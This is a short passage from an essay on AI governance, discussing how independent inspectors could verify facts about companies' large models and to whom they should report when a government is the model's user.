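Inspectors could supply some of those facts without judging national power. They could establish which large models a company has, how much computing power each uses, who may give it instructions and whether the logs are complete. A legislature could forbid particular acts, such as breaking into another company's network, and inspectors could look for evidence of them. Lawmakers would still have to choose which facts to collect, but they could debate that choice in public.

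This division of labor works less well when the government is the user. If the example site's tenant helped an administration monitor its critics, a report sent only to that administration would not protect those critics. The inspectors would need to report to a court or to a legislative committee that included the opposition, and would need legal protection against dismissal for their findings.
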